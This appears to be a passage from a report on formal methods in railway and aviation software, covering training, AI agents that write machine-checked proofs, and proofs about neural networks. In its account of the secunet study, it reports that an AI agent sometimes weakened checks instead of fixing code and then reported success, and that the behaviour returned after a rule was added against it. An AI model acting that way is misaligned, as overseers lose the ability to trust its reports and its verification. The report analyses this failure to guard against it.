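Engineers can learn to use a well-supported method within weeks. The Airbus developers had 12 days' training before they began. CLEARSY found that introductory courses in B and close support during the first months were enough to set up development teams. According to Lecomte and colleagues, such a team usually has one "local guru", often with a doctorate, and several software engineers comfortable with abstraction. These reports come from organisations that had already chosen the methods and had specialists available, so another company should not expect a short course to produce a self-sufficient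 team.

In several surveys summarised by Gleirscher and colleagues, many practitioners considered formal methods promising but hard to learn, expensive, and difficult to maintain and fit into existing processes. Respondents also worried that models would leave out something important. Gleirscher and colleagues partly blame universities, which teach formal methods that students rarely go on to apply, and researchers who communicate badly with practitioners.

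Ferrari and colleagues' study of formal tools for railways gives a different impression, concluding that usability and maturity were not major problems, despite poor graphical interfaces. The main obstacle for most of the tools was fitting them into a company's development process. Three assessors examined 13 tools, and seven of these were then demonstrated to staff of a railway company, who filled in a standard usability questionnaire. The staff did not use the tools themselves, so the study is better evidence about how a tool looks to a newcomer than about how long it takes to learn to complete a proof.

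The surveys measure opinions, not how many qualified people the industry needs, so the evidence for a shortage is mostly indirect. For example, CLEARSY's chip design project occupied the company's best people. Even using software that others have already proved can require rare skills. Heiser and colleagues write that ordinary industrial developers find seL4 largely unapproachable, and that companies seem to have abandoned several projects based on it within a few years.

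People also disagree about which part of the work is difficult. In "Seven Myths of Formal Methods", Hall called it a myth that formal methods require highly trained mathematicians. He argued that formal methods are mostly about writing specifications, that "the mathematics for specification is easy", and that any practising engineer should know it. Donaldson disagreed in 2026. In his experience, writing specifications is harder than Hall suggests, and many formal methods also require proofs, which can be a major challenge.

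Hall seems right about the mathematics and Donaldson about the work. The braking inequality uses only school algebra, but an engineer could easily forget to round up or overlook that *a* might be zero. The bugs researchers found in the specifications of verified distributed systems did not involve advanced mathematics either. Luckcuck and colleagues, cited by Gleirscher and colleagues, surveyed formal methods for robots and concluded that formalisation remains the most critical and most difficult task. A company hiring a formal methods expert should therefore value experience of trains or aircraft at least as highly as a degree in logic. For a proof engineer, practice with the particular prover matters more.

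### How to need fewer specialists

Projects can reduce their need for proof engineers by having tools do the routine refinement, as Siemens did for the Roissy shuttle. A specialist still had to write and maintain the tool's refinement rules, but that work applied to the whole model and could be reused for later ones.

Another is to give engineers a specialised language that hides the proof. Cogent is a language for writing low-level system software. Ringer and colleagues explain that its compiler produces both C code and a proof, for the proof assistant Isabelle, that the C code is correct. The programmer does not have to write that proof. But the proof shows only that the C code matches the Cogent program, so if the programmer forgets to round up in Cogent, the C code will round down too. An engineer would still have to specify and prove the braking property separately.

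Formal data validation needs even less knowledge of proof. The engineers who write the rules must understand signalling and know how to express a condition in mathematical notation. A technical referee helps them with harder rules, such as one that requires a one-to-one match between two sets of equipment.

For proofs of whole systems, CLEARSY reduced its dependence on specialists by using smaller models. A single model of an entire signalling system would have needed hundreds of events and tens of refinement levels. On the New York projects, CLEARSY's engineers instead wrote separate models, each one or two pages long, which people without expertise in Event-B could read. Lecomte and colleagues report that this work requires engineers who can reason well, but no longer the company's best practitioners.

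Companies can also reserve their specialists for work nobody else can do. At Dassault, an expert sets up an analysis that ordinary verification engineers then re-run. AI may take over much of the writing and repair of proofs, which would change how many proof engineers a project needs. The project would still need someone who can explain to an assessor why the inequality is in the right direction.

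## Does proof still serve when AI writes the software or is part of it?

Proof becomes more valuable when AI writes the software, because a proof checker works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. When engineers have trained part of the software on data, such as a neural network that detects runways in camera images, proof can still establish useful properties. However, it usually cannot establish the most important one, in this case that the network identifies runways correctly, because nobody knows how to state it formally.

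### Why the author of a proof does not matter

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text and code, can propose proofs repeatedly while a conventional program checks every step. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRocq, an AI agent that writes proofs for the proof assistant Rocq. AutoRocq tried 59 steps to prove one statement about a test program. Rocq rejected the 48 that failed, so they did no harm, and AutoRocq completed the proof in under three minutes.

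AutoRocq proved only 30.9 per cent of the statements that Tu and colleagues took from programs, but the technology has improved quickly. Donaldson considers the best models of late 2025 a step change in formal proof. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proved part of CertiCoq correct. CertiCoq is a compiler that translates Rocq's language into C. The researchers guided the agent, occasionally explained the reasoning in ordinary language and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the proof themselves.

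People still have to get the specification right. An AI agent asked to calculate a train's braking distance could round it down and write a contract requiring the result to be no greater than the true distance, when it should be no less. The code would meet that contract, so a sound prover would accept the proof, and the train would still overrun. To notice the error, a reviewer would have to know what the braking distance is used for.

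A human author can misunderstand a requirement too, but AI adds the risk that one agent may write the specification, the code and the tests, and repeat the same misunderstanding in all three. De Millo and colleagues objected decades ago that a proof is worth little unless people derived the program and its specification independently. A project can restore some of that independence by having a person write the contracts, or at least review them against the written requirements.

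The assumptions need the same review, since a valid proof can reach a false conclusion from a false assumption. Faults in the proof checker may also matter more than before. An AI agent can try thousands of proofs and stop at the first one that passes, so it is more likely than a person to find, by chance, a bug that makes the checker accept an invalid proof.

### The secunet study

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports on a large trial at the German security company secunet, in which AI agents wrote encryption and secure communication software in SPARK, the version of Ada designed for proof. Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 during the trial and saw no change in quality. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for the agents.

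The agent started from a written standard or description. It wrote tests, contracts and code, then ran the tests and the SPARK prover. For each unproved obligation, it decided whether the cause was a bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant or a limitation of the prover, and tried a suitable repair. A proof engineer makes much the same diagnosis. The automatic provers could not prove two kinds of statement, so the agent wrote proofs of them for the proof assistant Isabelle.

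The prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations for 77,700 lines of code, but what was proved varied by module. In the strongest cases, the proof shows that the code computes what a formal model specifies. In most others, it shows only that there are no run-time errors.

| Software | What the proof covered | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Code computes what a formal model specifies | Published test values |
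| Ed25519 signatures | No run-time errors | Published test values |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and XMSS, designed to resist quantum computers | No run-time errors | Published test values |
| LMS/HSS signatures | No run-time errors, and a signature made with a new key passes verification | Published test values, other implementations |
| Certificate authority | Correct reading of data formats; elsewhere, no run-time errors | Unit tests, use in secure connections |
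| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH communication | No run-time errors | Exchanges with independent software |
| Hash map (a data store) written by a person | Code computes what a formal model specifies | Unit tests |

The total includes 5,039 obligations, about a tenth, from the hash map, although a person wrote its code and contracts. None of the communication software has a proof that it follows its standard or that it is secure.

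Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took roughly 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from one module, FrodoKEM, which took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable program and proof. Counting review and the preparation of the agent's instructions lowers the ratio from 40 to about 20. FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model charges.

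Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only. The proofs for both versions of FrodoKEM showed only the absence of run-time errors, so the ratio may not apply to proofs that a program does what it should. It also comes from one developer's time on one module. Even a fivefold saving, however, would make proof more affordable for suppliers who have found it too expensive.

### Faults that survived the proofs

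One fault was in the SSH software, which protects remote logins. Both computers must calculate their encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. The prover still verified every proof obligation, because none specified the order. The connection also appeared to start correctly, because the opening exchange depended on only one of the two values. Decryption failed when the agent's software exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which revealed the mistake.

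If both computers had run the agent's software, they would have made the same mistake, and it would not have disrupted communication between them. A railway supplier could have the same problem if one agent wrote the software for both the train and the trackside equipment. Each side would pass its proofs, and the two would pass a test together, despite the shared mistake.

Another fault was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. The code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. It had no run-time errors and matched the published test values for that size. Checking it against the test values for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

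The agent also sometimes weakened the check instead of fixing the code, and then reported success. A human reviewer caught this and Philipp added a rule against it, but the behaviour later returned in another form. A project should therefore use a tool to list every unproved assumption and all code left out of the proof, and a person should justify each entry. An assessor should read that list before the number of proof obligations discharged.

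Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications that tools can read. A proof obligation derived from such a specification would have failed when the agent swapped the two values. Another suggestion is to have several independent agents write the same program, which railway engineers call diverse programming, now that each version costs so little. The 27 human-written versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together far more often than chance would explain, and agents trained on much the same text might share even more mistakes. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with agents.

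### Which problems of scale AI eases

Donaldson divides the obstacles to formal methods into four problems of scale, and expects AI to help with them unequally:

| Problem | What AI can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are long and laborious | Write proofs and loop invariants for a checker to accept or reject | Mistakes in the specification |
| Real programming languages need elaborate tools | Build prototypes and connect existing tools cheaply | Turning prototypes into reliable, long-lived tools |
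| Few people have the skills, and changes break proofs | Help beginners and repair broken proofs | Deep expertise, which still takes time to acquire |
| Automatic analysis runs out of time or memory | Adjust solver settings and models | The number of states to explore |

Donaldson writes that "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". AI should therefore help with some railway tasks more than others. An agent can attempt proof obligations like the roughly 2,250 that people had to prove by hand on Line 14. It cannot reduce the number of possible states in an interlocking that has 10²⁷ of them, although it might suggest a good way to divide the interlocking.

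AI could affect the maintenance of proofs more than the writing of first proofs. De Millo and colleagues had argued that verifying a modified program is as hard as verifying the original. Donaldson thinks this argument would be much weaker if AI could update proofs as the code changes. That would help aircraft and railway suppliers, who maintain the same software for decades, though they would still have to review any change to the specification.

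Donaldson also predicts that fewer people will have deep expertise, because learning often comes from being stuck, and that many more will know enough to be effective. This could become a problem for certification, since assessors need deep expertise to question a result. Donaldson has a stake in these predictions as a leader of Keystone, a publicly funded project that uses AI to build formally verified software for running language models.

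### FORGE and evidence for certification

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the kind of evidence that safety standards require. In their FORGE system, an AI model writes a Java program from a list of requirements. FORGE automatically extracts formal models from the program and gives them to three verification tools, which use deductive proof, model checking and a proof assistant. If a tool finds a problem, FORGE turns it into an instruction for the next attempt.

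Wei and colleagues used FORGE to write control software for two ground robots and an underwater vehicle. The programs had 221 to 618 lines and 23 to 81 requirements each.

| Feedback to the AI model | Runs | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| From all the tools | 15 | 15 |
| None, with a single attempt | 30 | 0 |
| From the compiler and model extraction only | 15 | 0 |

With full feedback, every run succeeded within three attempts. The comparison supports the claim that the verification tools were necessary, but "0 out of 30" may overstate how dangerous the first drafts were. All ten drafts for one robot had the same clash with a reserved word, and all ten for the other failed to compile.

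The three tools found different problems. One robot's program had a final mode in which it did nothing. Two tools accepted this, but the proof assistant could not prove that the program always had a next step. FORGE had the AI model add a step that changed nothing, and the proof then succeeded. Wei and colleagues describe the original behaviour as benign, so the repair allowed the proof to go through but did not make the program safer.

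Early versions of FORGE generated some empty proof obligations, which amounted to "true" and which any prover would accept. Wei and colleagues replaced them and added an automatic check for any that remained. A count of discharged obligations cannot reveal this fault, because the empty ones are counted too.

Wei and colleagues describe their results as evidence towards a safety case rather than certification. An applicant would also need to validate the requirements, show independence, qualify the tools and manage changes. Nobody has yet shown to a certification standard that the extracted models mean the same as the Java program. FORGE spares developers from reading the formal models, but under DO-333 somebody must still confirm that each formal statement represents the written requirement.

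Neither Philipp nor Wei and colleagues report submitting their proofs to an authority or assessor, so their studies cannot show whether one would accept them. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) applies to AI the usual principle that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An applicant could argue that an agent needs no qualification because a suitably qualified checker verifies every proof. This argument would not cover a specification the agent wrote, unless a person also reviewed it.

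Companies are already promoting AI for certification work. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA chose Xcert AI, a product designed to help engineers work through certification requirements, as one of ten finalists in a competition. Conference delegates voted on the winners. Being a finalist is good publicity, but it does not mean that a regulator has approved anything the product writes.

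### What engineers can prove of a neural network

A neural network calculates its output from its inputs and a large set of numbers called weights. The weights are set by a training process, not by engineers, and the process adjusts them until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. The program that calculates the output is short and conventional, and engineers can specify it, test it and prove that it never overflows. But the same program could run a network that recognises runways or one that recognises cats. The two networks differ in their weights, and no requirement corresponds to any individual weight.

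Structural coverage is little help, because a few tests may run every line of the program. Engineers can instead treat the whole network as a formula made of simple units called neurons, and try to prove properties of it. A common kind of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise.

Take a network with one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

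- *p* = the larger of 0 and *x*;
- *q* = the larger of 0 and −*x*.

Its output is *y* = *p* + *q*, and the engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1. An analysis that tracks only ranges finds that *p* and *q* each lie between 0 and 1, so it reports that *y* might reach 2. This is a false alarm, because *p* and *q* can never both be positive.

An exact proof has two cases. If *x* is positive, then *p* = *x* and *q* = 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. Otherwise *p* = 0 and *q* = −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. Within each case the network is linear arithmetic, which solvers handle well. But the number of cases can double with every neuron.

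### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for much avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. A network has about 13,000 weights and 300 neurons, so the number of cases could reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

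In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a solver that splits a neuron into two cases only when it cannot avoid doing so. They used it to check ten properties, including these three:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching head-on, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tried |
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; the solver ran out of time on the other four |
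| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the next advice is that or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tried |

The first result covers every combination of inputs in its range, which no amount of testing could do. But that range includes only aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, flying at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second. A network could satisfy this property and still give bad advice ten seconds earlier, when a turn would help much more.

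Each property also covers a single piece of advice. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would have to model how both move, how quickly they respond, and how the advice changes during the encounter. They would also have to show that rounding errors in the solver and in the aircraft's computer cannot change the result.

Later tools handle much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove narrower properties. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A tool may therefore prove a property of one network in seconds and fail on another of the same size.

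### How to specify "recognise a runway"

ACAS Xu is a favourable example for proof because its inputs are physical quantities with clear meanings, and engineers already had a table to compare the networks with. MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, used ACAS Xu and two harder examples, speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft. Those two are harder because nobody has a formula that defines which sounds are the word "descend" or which pictures show a crack.

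An engineer can write "if the image shows a runway, the network reports one", but a formal proof requires a mathematical definition of "shows a runway". If anyone could write that definition, there would be little need to train a network.

Engineers can instead prove robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Suppose a camera produces greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, and the network correctly finds the runway in one photograph. The engineer proves that it still does so if any or all of the pixels become up to two shades lighter or darker. Each pixel can take five values, so the proof covers 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, a number with nearly 7,000 digits.

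All those images look the same to a person. The proof does not cover the same runway in fog, at dusk or from slightly further left. Engineers can describe some of these changes mathematically, such as a uniform change in brightness, and prove that the network is robust to them. They still need tests on real images to find out how often the network misses a runway, and those tests have the same statistical limits as any others.

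Another approach is to prove that the rest of the system is safe whatever the network does. Suppose a train has a conventional program that orders braking when the distance left, *d*, is no longer than the braking distance, *b*. The supplier adds a camera and a network that can also order braking if it detects an obstacle. Engineers can prove:

*for every output of the network, if d ≤ b, the system orders braking.*

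The proof does not depend on how well the network recognises anything. If the network misses an obstacle, the train is no less safe than it would be without the camera, provided nobody has relaxed another precaution because the camera is there. A false alarm causes unnecessary braking, which can itself be dangerous. But this arrangement protects the train only from dangers that the conventional program can detect. If a driverless train relies on the network alone to spot people on the track, its safety case must include evidence of how often the network misses them.

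### Guidance for aircraft

ForMuLA, a joint study by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, examined the use of formal methods for machine learning. According to EASA, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The study deliberately recommends no particular tools. Its example was a network that estimates how much longer equipment will last, according to slides by Cofer (2023) of Collins. One useful property might be that more wear never increases the predicted life, which engineers can state exactly.

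Cofer also compares inputs near the edge of a network's intended operating conditions with the abnormal inputs that DO-178C requires applicants to consider. The slides present formal methods as an "anticipated" means of compliance, which encourages applicants to propose them but does not guarantee that a particular proof will earn credit.

EASA's approach to learned components focuses largely on the training data and the learning process. In its 2026 paper, EASA explains that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from either, and may be hard to describe by breaking requirements into smaller ones. An applicant may therefore have to show how it selected and labelled the data, whether they represent real operating conditions, and how the model performs on unseen data. Formal proof of robustness can support this evidence but cannot replace it, because a robust network can still be consistently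 wrong.

The detailed rules are still under development. In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight, and systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

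EASA's consultation on a new issue of its concept paper on AI ended in August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds symbolic AI, advanced automation that may operate with no person present, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and the American engineering body SAE International as ARP6983. The drafting group dates from 2019. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. A presentation to an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting reports, including one on example uses, are due in mid-2027.

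EASA sets objectives for developers, but no regulatory guidelines yet explain which tools and methods to use to meet them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). A company planning to offer proofs about a neural network should discuss which properties to prove with the authority before training it, since a proof of the wrong property will earn little credit.

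### Guidance for railways

Railway software standards give less guidance on learned components. The 2011 edition of EN 50128 listed AI as a way to correct faults and did not recommend it at any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Even after the coming amendment on AI, engineers following EN 50716 will still be expected to trace each component to a written requirement. This suits software that an AI agent has written and proved much better than it suits a neural network. A supplier that wanted a network to perform a SIL 4 function would have to build most of the safety argument itself. It would probably be easier to give the network a role in which a proved program can override its output.
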